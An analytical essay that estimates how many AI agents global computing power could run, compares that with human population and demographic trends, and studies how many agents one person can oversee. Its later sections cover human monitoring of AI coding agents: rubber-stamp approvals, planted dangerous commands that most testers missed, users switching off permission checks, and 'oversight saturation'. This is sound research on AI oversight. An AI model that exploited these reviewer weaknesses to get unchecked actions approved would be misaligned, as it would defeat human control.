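If agent capacity kept growing at 4.6 times a year, it would double every five and a half months and rise about 21-fold in two years. But a single year is not much to extrapolate from, and the number of agents may grow more slowly than the capacity to run them, because companies can use the extra capacity to run larger models or to run the same number of agents faster. Even growth of 2.5 times a year, though, would be far faster than any human population grows or shrinks.

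A leading AI company's computing capacity can also grow faster than the world's, because the company can take over chips that others are using. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Epoch AI points out that this faster growth cannot continue indefinitely. Once the leading companies have most of the chips, they can keep growing as fast only if the world builds chips faster, and capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

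### What could slow it down

Epoch AI bases its estimate on the memory constraint. Dean expected high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processors, to limit growth in the number of chips to about 1.65 times a year through 2027. Better designs would multiply computing power by a further 1.35 times a year. After 2027, Dean expected a shortage of silicon wafers to slow growth in chip numbers to around 1.25 times a year. With the same improvement in design, the computing power produced would then grow only about 1.7 times a year. Outsiders can't observe any of this precisely. For example, Epoch AI's supply chain analysis uses companies' revenue and average prices to estimate the number of chips, since companies don't report sales of each chip.

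Electricity also limits how many agents can be run. Nvidia's GB300 system sustained about 61,000 agents per megawatt in results reported by Wccftech. At that rate, 1.9 billion agents would need about 31 gigawatts. The same power would run far fewer agents on a frontier model. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing now uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state, so powering all the new chips would be a very large task but a plausible one. Newer chips also need less power per agent. The GB300 system runs more than 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200.

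Li and Bye warn that delays in building data centres could also postpone when the chips start running, so the agents they could support may not appear by the end of 2027. Money could run short as well. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use up savings to keep building at the same rate.

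Demand is the hardest of these limits to judge. Li and Bye calculate that a fifth of the projected hardware would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if it served customers at current prices. Leading AI companies' revenues would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if they kept growing fivefold each year. The capacity and revenue ranges imply a price of about $9 to $90 for each hour that a frontier agent runs. At those prices, $1 trillion a year would pay for 1 to 13 million agents working around the clock, far fewer than the chips could support.

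A fall in prices would change this result. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The same trillion dollars could pay for many more agents of today's quality, if customers had work for them. Demand seems to exceed supply for now, and Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A shortage in 2026 could still be followed by a glut in 2028, because companies order chips and data centres years before they know how much customers will buy.

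Some work is also hard to divide among more agents. A July 2026 report by Epoch AI argues that even millions of automated AI researchers might be held back by the difficulty of splitting up their work, coordinating it and combining the results. A company in that position might prefer a few thousand fast agents to a million slow ones.

### How many agents are running now?

Public evidence on how many agents are at work is mostly indirect. OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on one mathematics problem, but that direct count covers a single project. According to Epoch AI, coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. OpenAI is one of the companies most likely to use agents heavily, and this growth can't continue for long, since doubling every month for a year would be a 4,096-fold increase.

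Surveys show how widespread AI use is but not how many agents it involves. In a poll by Epoch AI and Ipsos, one in five US workers said AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. Some may run several agents all day, while others may ask a chatbot for a summary once a week. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) notes that most AI products, including most sold as agents, still answer a command and then wait for the next one. Such a product might be open all day but work for only a few minutes.

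This makes company announcements poor evidence. Suppose a bank announces that it has deployed 5,000 agents. If these are saved sets of instructions that each run for a minute a day, an average of only 3.5 are running at any moment. If they are continuous sessions, they run for as many hours as 21,000 full-time employees work. The announcement is true in both cases. Companies also have reasons to choose the larger number, since it may impress investors or help to sell software.

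Market forecasts have the same problem with definitions and also rely on guesses about future sales. A forecast of a billion agents in 2030 would be useful for estimating the demand for oversight only if it also included how many hours the agents would run and what they would do. The number of tokens agents generate and the number of hours their sessions are active would both be better measures of use than the number of agents. AI companies could publish both without revealing what their customers are working on.

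### What counts as one agent?

The number of AI agents can vary by a factor of more than 60 depending only on how an agent is defined. The table applies different definitions to the 19 trillion tokens a day that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025. The third row uses 01.me's definition of a digital employee. The last two rows use the lowest and highest target speeds in Artificial Analysis's benchmark, as reported by Forkast.

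| What counts as one agent | Tokens a day | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed for eight hours | 240,000 | 80 million |
| A day's work on METR's software tasks | 0.8–8 million | 2.4–24 million |
| 100 tokens a second, 40 hours a week | 2.1 million on average | 9 million |
| 20 tokens a second without a break | 1.7 million | 11 million |
| 180 tokens a second without a break | 15.6 million | 1.2 million |

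Speed accounts for the difference between the last two rows, and it affects both how many agents the hardware can run and how we count them. In Dean's example, 1,000 of the hypothetical 2027 chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The second arrangement has 1/440 as many agents but produces about 1/15 as many tokens.

Agents also spend part of each session running tools and waiting instead of generating tokens, as SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference* describes. If an agent spends 50 minutes of every hour waiting for software tests to finish, its session stays open, but a chip can serve other agents during the wait. Counting open sessions therefore overstates how much agents are doing, while counting only the agents generating text at a given moment leaves out those about to act.

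Subagents make the count even more ambiguous. A firm running 100 sessions that each start nine subagents has either 100 agents or 1,000, depending on whether subagents are counted. Its human attention per agent-hour is ten times higher under the first count than the second. The right count for oversight depends on whether a person checks only the finished job or has to look at what each subagent did.

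Agents of the same speed can also differ in quality. An agent running a cheap model counts the same as a frontier agent, but it may make more mistakes and need more correction, or it may do only simple work that needs little checking. The 1.9 billion agents in Epoch AI's highest estimate could therefore need either more or less oversight than the 171 million frontier agents that the same chips could run instead.

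## How much of the change in the ratio comes from falling birth rates?

Falling birth rates account for very little of the change. The number of agents that the world's chips can run has lately been growing several-fold a year, while the human population is still growing by around 1% a year. Birth rates would matter more if the number of agents levelled off. They could also affect the ratio indirectly, if ageing countries automate faster or if a smaller population produces fewer ideas.

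### Agents per person

Li and Bye compare their estimates with a US population of 342 million, of whom about 100 million are knowledge workers. The table below makes the comparison for the whole world, dividing Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2027 by today's population of 8.2 billion. For working hours, it uses a labour force of 3.5 billion, assuming that 70% of the 5 billion people aged 18 to 64 have or want a job.

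| Case | Concurrent agents | Agents per 1,000 people | Full-time equivalents | Share of the world labour force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, low | 33 million | 4 | 140 million | 4% |
| Frontier models, high | 171 million | 21 | 700 million | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 232 | 8 billion | 230% |

People outnumber concurrent agents in all three cases, by more than four to one even if all the chips run the efficient model. In that case, though, the agents would supply more than twice as many working hours as the whole human labour force. If one person in a thousand were an overseer, each would have 4, 21 or 232 agents to watch, depending on the case.

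If only a fifth of the computing power ran agents, DeepSeek agents would supply a little under half as many hours as the human labour force.

The ratios also differ greatly between countries. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Stewart. If agents were distributed in the same way, the United States would have about 1.4 billion of them in the DeepSeek case, or four for every American. Even under the lowest estimate, it would have 24 million frontier agents, which would work as many hours as its 100 million knowledge workers. But many of these agents would work for customers abroad, and their overseers could live anywhere.

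### Splitting the growth into its parts

The number of agents per person can rise because there are more agents or because there are fewer people. Growth rates compound, so the way to separate the two is to take the logarithm of each year's change:

$$\ln(\text{growth of ratio})=\ln(\text{growth of agents})-\ln(\text{growth of population})$$

Suppose the number of agents grows 4.6-fold a year, as Li found the capacity to run them did in the latest year of data, and the population falls by 1% a year, roughly what a fertility rate of 1.55 would produce once population momentum had run out. Growth in agents then contributes ln 4.6, or 1.526, to the yearly fall in the log of the ratio, and population decline contributes −ln 0.99, or 0.010. Population decline therefore accounts for 0.010 of the total 1.536, or about 0.7% of the change.

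The table repeats the calculation with slower growth rates. The last column shows how long growth in agents would take to change the ratio as much as halving the human population would.

| Growth of agents each year | Where the rate comes from | Share of the change due to demography | Time equal to halving humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6-fold | Capacity to run agents, latest year | 0.7% | 5.5 months |
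| 3.3-fold | Total AI computing power since 2022 | 0.8% | 7 months |
| 2.5-fold | New AI computing power since 2024 | 1.1% | 9 months |
| 1.7-fold | Dean's forecast for chip production after 2027 | 1.9% | 16 months |
| 1.09-fold | Industrial robots in 2024 | 10% | 8 years |

The result hardly depends on which measure of computing growth is right. For comparison, the bottom row uses industrial robots, which multiply much more slowly than software. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites the International Federation of Robotics, which counted 4.664 million industrial robots in use in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. If AI agents multiplied only that fast, population decline would account for about a tenth of the rise in the ratio.

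All of these figures exaggerate the role of birth rates in the coming decades, because the world's population isn't falling yet. On the UN's central path, it grows by an average of about 0.4% a year until 2084, which slightly holds down the number of agents per person. The central forecasts from the UN and IHME both have more people alive in 2100 than today. That larger population alone would lower the number of agents per person by 20% on the UN's figures and by 7% on IHME's.

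If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year after 2027, the chips could run as many frontier agents as there are people today, 8.2 billion, by 2030 or 2031. If the population shrank by 1% a year over the same period, the number of agents would reach that of people six to nine days sooner.

### When demography would matter

If the human population falls by 1% a year, that decline would account for a tenth of the change in the ratio only if growth in the number of agents slowed to about 9.5% a year, and for half only if it slowed to 1%. Growth of 4.6-fold can't last for decades, so it may eventually slow to one of these rates.

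Suppose the number of agents rises to 10 billion by the time the human population peaks at about the same number, and then stays there. Falling birth rates will cause all of the later change in the ratio. If fertility settles at 1.5, the population will eventually halve every 62 years, so the number of agents per person will double just as often. But the increase from the high frontier estimate for 2027 to one agent per person is 48-fold, or about five and a half doublings. Population decline would take nearly 350 years to change the ratio by as much again.

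The number of agents may also change as the population falls. If agents mostly work for people, demand for them may fall too. For example, if each person wants 20 agents, there will be 20 agents per person whether the population is 10 billion or 1 billion. In Kelly's scenario, agents mostly serve other agents, so their customers would not disappear as the population fell. There is no sign yet that either kind of demand is limiting the number of agents, since Sevilla finds that demand for tokens is growing faster than supply.

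A single country's population can fall much faster. At a fertility rate of 0.8, close to South Korea's, the population would eventually halve every 22 years, a decline of about 3% a year. This decline would account for 2% of the change in the ratio if the number of agents grew 4.6-fold a year, and about 27% if it grew as fast as the number of industrial robots. The UN's projection for China implies a slower average decline of about 1% a year through 2100.

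The location of chips affects differences between countries much more than falling birth rates do. Stewart's shares imply that the United States has received about 30 times as much AI computing power per person as China. If China's stock of chips stayed fixed, its population would have to halve almost five times to close that gap, which would take over 300 years at the UN's projected pace. These national ratios are only a rough guide, because a ministry in Seoul can rent agents that run in Texas.

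As populations age, the number of potential overseers would also fall faster than the total population. About 61% of people are now between 18 and 64. If that share fell below 40%, as in Spears and colleagues' scenario with long lifespans and 1.2 children per woman, the number of agents per working-age person would rise by a factor of about 1.5, on top of the effect of a smaller population. If the number of agents grows 4.6-fold a year, it produces the same change in a little over three months. The effect of aging also happens only once, since the age structure stabilizes if fertility and lifespans stop changing.

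### Does ageing speed up automation?

Birth rates could still matter if they affect the number of AI agents. A country short of young workers has a reason to automate, so some of the growth attributed to AI in the calculation above might be a response to falling birth rates.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, found good evidence of such a response for industrial robots. They compared 60 countries between 1993 and 2014, and measured ageing by the change from 1990 to 2025, partly a forecast, in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55. They included future ageing because a robot lasts about 12 years, so a firm that buys one must consider the workers it will be able to hire later.

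Countries that aged faster added more robots. A rise of 10 percentage points in the ageing measure was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers over the period, compared with an average increase of about 3. Ageing alone accounted for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries, and about half of the gap between Germany and the United States.

Causation could also run the other way, for example if countries with more automated factories attract fewer young migrants. To rule that out, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which robots could not have influenced, and found a slightly larger effect. Ageing between 1950 and 1990 did not predict robot adoption after 1993, as expected if firms respond to present and future shortages. The effect was also stronger in industries that rely heavily on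 younger and middle-aged workers. A 10-point rise in ageing added 0.25 robots a year per thousand workers in chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, but only 0.05 in textiles.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's explanation is that workers up to about 55 do most of the manual work in factories. When there are fewer of them relative to older people, their wages rise and robots become more economical. This effect depends on the mix of ages, and Acemoglu and Restrepo found no link between changes in total population and the use of robots after accounting for ageing. Abeliansky and Prettner, working at the same time, had linked automation to slower population growth itself. If Acemoglu and Restrepo are right, the extra push towards automation would fade once a country's age structure had settled, even if its population kept shrinking.

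The results are much weaker evidence about AI agents. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no effect of ageing on the adoption of computers, which are closer to AI agents than welding robots are. In their model, older workers specialise in services and office support, so ageing makes their labour relatively plentiful. By the same logic, ageing would weaken the case for automating office work, at least until those workers retired. The distribution of AI chips doesn't fit the theory well either. The United States has received most of them, although it was ageing more slowly than the average rich country.

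Ageing could explain differences between countries without explaining the worldwide increase. The average number of robots per thousand workers rose from 0.87 to 5.05 in the half of the sample that aged fastest (5.8-fold, or about 8.7% a year) and from 0.40 to 1.90 in the other half (4.8-fold, or about 7.7% a year). These raw averages don't adjust for other differences between the two groups, but they suggest that ageing affected how many robots a country had more than how fast that number grew in percentage terms. An extra percentage point a year would be negligible next to the growth rates of AI agents.

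South Korea and Japan might show a stronger effect. In 2014, South Korea had 19.7 industrial robots per thousand industrial workers and Japan had 13.8, compared with 8.4 in the United States. But Acemoglu and Restrepo had to leave Japan out of their main result because the robotics federation stopped counting some Japanese machines as robots in 2000. South Korea was ageing fastest and adopting the most robots of any country in their sample, but they checked and found that the result did not depend on it.

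The South Korean army is a clear example of the pressure from falling birth rates. About 238,000 children were born in the country in 2024, roughly 122,000 of them boys. If every boy from yearly cohorts of that size served for 18 months, they would fill about 183,000 places at any time in the 2040s. South Korean defence planners want unmanned systems to do some of the work of the missing soldiers, so low birth rates would raise the number of machines per person. But armies with plenty of recruits buy drones too, and a drone with its own human pilot doesn't raise the number of machines per overseer. For oversight, it matters more whether a shortage of soldiers would tempt an army to let one operator control ten drones.

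Machines developed for ageing countries also spread to others. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that fast-ageing countries patent and export more automation technology. AI models spread faster than robots because a company can offer the same model almost everywhere on the day of release. If ageing spurs the development of AI agents, it would therefore raise their number worldwide, and a country's own birth rate would be a poor predictor of how many agents it uses.

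### Fewer people, fewer ideas

A shrinking population could also slow the growth of AI. In many economic models, living standards rise because people discover new ideas, which everyone can then use. Jones (2022) points out in *The End of Economic Growth?* that these models usually assume a constant or growing population. If the population falls instead, living standards in these models stagnate while the population gradually vanishes. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet" and the alternative, in which population and living standards keep growing, the "Expanding Cosmos".

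A simple version of the reasoning shows why growth ends. Suppose a constant share of people do research, and living standards grow in proportion to the number of researchers. If growth is now $g$ a year and the population shrinks at a rate $\eta$, then growth after $t$ years is $ge^{-\eta t}$. Adding this up over all future time gives

$$\frac{\text{final living standards}}{\text{living standards today}}=e^{g/\eta}$$

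If growth starts at 2% a year and the population falls by 1% a year, living standards would rise about 7.4-fold in total and then stop rising. If growth starts at 1%, they would rise only 2.7-fold. The total rise would be smaller if ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

The same reasoning applies to the ideas behind better chips and AI models. If these ideas could come only from people, a smaller population would reduce the number of overseers and eventually slow the growth of agents. The ratio would then rise more slowly than in the calculation above, which treats the two growth rates as independent.

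Two things could keep ideas coming as the population falls. Another paper by Jones, whose abstract is quoted in For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, mentions the prospect of "finding new" Einsteins. These are talented people who never got the chance to do research because they were born in a poor country or faced barriers as women, and more of them could become researchers even in a shrinking population. The paper also mentions that AI could eventually augment or even replace human researchers.

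If AI replaced human researchers, the supply of new ideas would no longer depend on population. In the simple model, AI researchers count towards the total, so their growth can outweigh any fall in the number of people. The outcome is less clear if AI can do only part of the work. If every discovery still needed some human step, such as choosing the problem or checking the result, the number of people available for that step would limit the pace of discovery, however many agents did the rest. The dispute over oversight is very similar, because it is also about whether human time has to grow in proportion to what the agents do.

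AI seems likely to take over much of this research before depopulation slows it. At a decline of 1% a year, the number of human researchers would take about 70 years to halve, and the decline has not begun worldwide. AI systems already contribute to AI research and could be speeding up progress. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index and scored above the earlier trend, though Stewart cautions that this is only one data point. Still, Jones's argument gives little reason to expect falling birth rates to slow the growth of agents in the next few decades. It would be more relevant later if AI progress stalled.

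### Could more births or migration restore the ratio?

Higher birth rates would be a very slow way to get more overseers. A child born in 2027 will turn 20 in 2047, and someone who needs a degree and some experience will start later still. Dean forecasts that the number of chips will grow 25% a year after 2027. Even if the number of agents grew only that fast, there would be 87 times as many agents in 2047 as in 2027.

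Suppose births worldwide rose by half, from 135 million a year to about 200 million, and stayed there, which no policy has come close to achieving. There would be no extra adults for 20 years. After 40 years there would be about 1.3 billion more people aged 20 to 39, which would increase a working-age population of 5.9 billion by about 22%. The number of agents per working-age person would be 18% lower than without the extra births. At last year's rate, growth in the number of agents would offset that reduction in less than two months. Even if agents multiplied only as fast as industrial robots, there would be 31 times as many after 40 years.

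A policy that raised birth rates would reduce the supply of potential overseers for years before increasing it, because parents have less time to work. This trade-off is central to the model of ageing and AI in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026). In the model, each child takes a fixed share of the parents' time, so hours of work fall when fertility rises.

AI might itself raise birth rates a little. In Yango's model, better AI raises wages by making workers more productive, and richer households have more children. Longer lives lower birth rates because people save for a longer retirement. If AI replaces workers too easily, however, it lowers both wages and birth rates. Yango considers this unlikely because AI would have to be a much closer substitute for labour than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates may be a poor guide to agents that can do whole jobs,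 so even the direction of AI's effect on birth rates is uncertain.

Jones finds that even a society following the best possible policy can become trapped on the path to an empty planet if it adopts the policy too late. Anyone who worries about long-run growth or the survival of large populations therefore has a reason to act early on birth rates. The finding gives little reason to expect the policy to help with overseeing AI, because most of the change in the ratio would happen before the extra children grew up.

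Migration has no such lag, because migrants can arrive as trained adults. It can quickly increase the number of available overseers in a country like South Korea, but it does not change the worldwide ratio, because it only moves people between countries. It could also slow automation somewhat in the countries that receive migrants. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite two American studies. In one, farms adopted mechanical harvesters after the United States excluded temporary Mexican workers. In the other, metal and equipment plants automated more in cities where fewer low-skilled immigrants had arrived. Both studies concern manual work, and an AI company that can run its agents anywhere has less reason to respond to the local supply of labour.

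Moving more of the existing population into oversight would do far more than either remedy. If the share of people who work as overseers rose from one in 1,000 to one in 100, population decline at a fertility rate of 1.5 would take more than 200 years to undo the gain.

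## How many AI agents can one person oversee?

In experiments with robots and drones, one person could handle between one and twelve machines. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has one remote worker on duty for every 43 cars, but these workers answer the cars' requests for help and don't watch them continuously. The limit for AI agents depends on how long an agent can work unattended and how long a person needs to check what it did. Evidence from coding agents suggests that people keep approving actions long after they stop checking them properly.

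### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can supervise without performance falling. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced it alongside neglect time, which measures a robot's autonomy. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to bring it back up. The standard formula is

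$$\text{fan-out}=\frac{NT}{IT}+1$$

If a machine can run unaided for 30 minutes and each intervention takes 3 minutes, a person can attend to ten other machines before the first one needs help again. The fan-out, or number of machines one person can oversee, is 30 ÷ 3 + 1, or 11.

This figure is an ideal because it assumes that the machines need help one after another, with no overlaps and no gaps. Real problems come at random, so some machines have to wait. A standard queueing calculation assumes random problems and repair times that vary around 3 minutes. With 11 machines, each one waits more than 6 minutes on average for its 3-minute fix, and only about 8 are running at any moment. With 8 machines, the average wait is a little over 3 minutes.

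Eight is also about the most a person could manage without being overworked. The person would be busy 66% of the time with 8 machines, 73% with 9 and 84% with 11. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time.

Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time (WT) to the formula:

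$$\text{fan-out}=\frac{NT}{IT+WT}+1$$

Waiting time includes the time before the person notices that a machine needs help and the time the machine spends in the queue. The person may also have to work out what the machine was doing, which lengthens the intervention. If this takes 2 minutes in the example, each intervention lasts 5 minutes and the fan-out falls from 11 to 7. If machines also wait an average of 5 minutes for attention, the fan-out falls to 4.

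Both formulas assume that the machines work independently on similar tasks, but AI agents often don't. When several agents write parts of the same program, correcting one may create work for the others, and a person has to understand both what each agent is doing and how the parts fit together.

### Experiments with robots and drones

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the idea in 2004 with simulated robots that searched a maze for ten targets. In each test, eight people competed for prizes. Each had 18 robots, more than anyone was expected to manage, and the researchers measured how many were active on average. The robots differed in how well they dealt with obstacles, and the researchers also varied the maze and the screen resolution.

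| What the robot does at an obstacle | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Fan-out, 35% obstacles and low-resolution screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off and keeps trying | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans a route around it | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

Better robots increased fan-out the most, but the environment mattered too. One person could run about nine planning robots in the easier maze and five in the harder one. The low-resolution screen forced people to scroll, which reduced fan-out by 16% to 23%.

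Faster robots reduced fan-out because they ran into trouble sooner. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robots, fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, so people couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time. AI agents can also differ in speed. The copies in Dean's example could run at either 45 or 1,350 tokens a second, and if both make mistakes equally often per token, the fast copies will need attention 30 times as often.

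Each robot also took more effort to supervise when people ran more of them. Olsen and Wood couldn't observe people's thinking, so they estimated the effort per robot by dividing the time each robot stayed active by the fan-out. For the robots that bounced off obstacles, this estimate was 19% to 40% higher when people ran more than four at once than in the three tests where they ran fewer than two. Olsen and Wood attribute the difference to monitoring the robots and switching between them.

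People's trust in the robots also mattered. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by letting robots run alone until they got stuck, but the results were much too high. In practice, people redirected robots before they got stuck, or gave them shorter goals than they could have managed. A machine's ability to work alone therefore sets an upper limit on fan-out, but a cautious supervisor may oversee far fewer machines than that limit allows.

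Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people each supervise four drones on a simulated mission to attack air defences, with one of four levels of computer assistance. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. Including the measured time that drones spent waiting for the person lowered the predicted fan-out (the number of drones one person can control) by 36% at the highest level, where the person had the least to do, and by up to 67% at the other levels.

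Most of the waiting happened because people did not notice that a drone needed attention. This accounted for 63% of waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. These delays averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waiting in a queue. Some people forgot to order a drone to fire and left it circling, while others let one fly into a danger zone.

More assistance didn't always help. One version of the software pointed out upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but people who used it fixated on improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The result is still a useful warning that a dashboard for AI agents can help with one problem but distract people from another.

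Cummings and Mitchell report that in earlier simulations people controlled 1 to 12 aircraft or 1 to 8 ground vehicles. But Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence in computer simulations that operators may be more effective working below their maximum capacity, so it may be unwise to give people as many machines as they can handle.

### Ratios in working systems

Waymo's ratio is much higher than those in the experiments. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo disclosed that about 70 remote assistance workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 70 × 4.2, or about 294, full-time workers. Waymo therefore needs roughly one full-time worker for every ten vehicles, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

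The remote workers answer requests for information, which a car sends when its software is uncertain what to do. The software can reject their advice, and the workers do not drive the cars or monitor them continuously. The ratio of 43 to 1 is therefore closer to the ratio of customers to staff at a telephone helpline than to the fan-out of a person watching 43 screens. It also depends on the software detecting that the car needs help, since a car will not send a request about a mistake it has not detected.

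We can't infer much from the ratio about how often the cars need help. The fleet provides more than 400,000 rides a week, and keeping 70 people on duty around the clock provides 11,760 staff hours a week, or at most 1.8 minutes per ride. If an average request took a minute and the staff were busy 70% of the time, they could answer about 1.2 requests per ride. The real number could be far lower. Senator Markey's office asked seven driverless-vehicle companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often remote staff intervene, and none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

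Regulators can also set the ratio. According to commentary reposted by Human Progress, China long required about one remote operator for every three driverless vehicles, partly for safety and partly out of concern about taxi drivers' jobs, but has since loosened the rule. If jobs were part of the reason, the old ratio is poor evidence of how many vehicles a person could safely supervise.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the best public figures for coding agents. In mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At eight hours per workday, that is about 25 agent-hours per person per day. The average person therefore had about three agents running at once if they all ran during office hours, or about one if they ran evenly through the day and night.

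Some people at OpenAI use agents much more heavily. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day at customer prices, while those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A growing number run four or more agents at once, counting the subagents their agents start.

OpenAI's figures measure how many agents people use, which may be fewer than they could handle. But over the previous six months, a person had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. It would be hard for one person to supervise hundreds of agents that need this much help.

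### How people supervise coding agents

Someone who read everything a coding agent wrote could supervise hardly more than one agent. By Anthropic's count, each message a user sends to Claude Code sets off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The agent writes about 2,400 words in the process, which take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A typical run between messages lasts only about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

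With 45 seconds of neglect time and ten minutes of interaction time, the formula gives a fan-out of 1.08. This is rough, because it combines the average number of words with the median run length, and the average run is longer. But even ten-minute runs would give a fan-out of only 2.

People using Claude Code leave most of the details to the agent. They make about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to more than 40% by their 750th session. Over the same period, the share of runs they interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%.

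Anthropic interprets the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. This is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting are mostly unrelated to danger. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or to correct it (32% of cases). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had got enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. An AI model identified these reasons by reading the sessions. The reasons suggest that experienced users pay attention to whether the work is going well, but not that they would notice a harmful action.

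People also supervise a smaller share of AI agents' actions on harder tasks. When businesses and developers used Anthropic's models directly, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Long unattended runs are still rare. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one run in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It rose smoothly, without jumping when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that agents could already have worked alone for longer than people let them. Olsen and Wood saw similar caution with robots. The number of agents per person could therefore rise quickly as people come to trust them more, even if the agents don't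 improve.

### Why people approve what they should stop

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped checking, because a perfectly careful person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. To find out whether people are checking, someone has to plant a request they should refuse.

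Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

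Adding reviewers would take many people. At the average detection rate, if five people checked each command independently, the chance that at least one of them would catch a dangerous one would be only about 52%. The real chance would probably be lower, because people tend to miss the same commands.

The experiment probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own work. The testers had no codebase of their own to lose, and some may have wanted to finish quickly. Part of the fall from 17% to 5% might be due to differences between testers, since people who click through requests quickly reach the fiftieth sooner. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to replace most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. Even if people were three times as attentive to their own projects, they would miss more than half of the dangerous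 commands.

Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. A company could count these users as overseers even though they have given up approving actions.

Reid and colleagues call the general problem oversight saturation. Agents produce more activity than people can examine, and scrutiny weakens in several ways:

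- **Automation bias.** Reviewers trust the machine's output too much and stop forming their own understanding of the task, so they can't tell when it is wrong.
- **Decision fatigue.** Repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex.
- **Disengagement.** Reviewers stop taking an active part in the process, and over time may lose the skills they need for it.

Their account draws on earlier research and doesn't estimate the size of each effect. Anthropic's experiment can't separate the effects either. The falling detection rate is consistent with decision fatigue, but testers who had seen 50 harmless requests in a row also had good reason to expect another.

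Cummings and Mitchell note that people lose track of a situation when they are bored or complacent, as well as when they are overloaded. This is a problem for anyone who wants to oversee more agents by making them more reliable. As the agents improve, the reviewer sees mistakes less often and may be less prepared for the next one.

Saturation can also go unnoticed until a harmful action gets through, because the organisation's records will show that a person approved every action. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend regularly inserting known errors among the actions sent for approval and measuring how many the reviewers catch. An organisation could use the same test to measure fan-out for AI agents, by adding agents until the reviewers' detection rate fell below an acceptable level.

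### Maven and the speed of targeting

Military targeting puts extreme pressure on human review. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is one target every 86 seconds or less, on average.

This rate doesn't show how long anyone spent examining each target. One officer approving every target in that time would have had less than a minute and a half for each. Twenty officers working in parallel could have spent up to 29 minutes on each, and staff may have examined some targets before the war began. To judge whether the review was adequate, we would need to know how many people took part, how long they had and how many targets they rejected.

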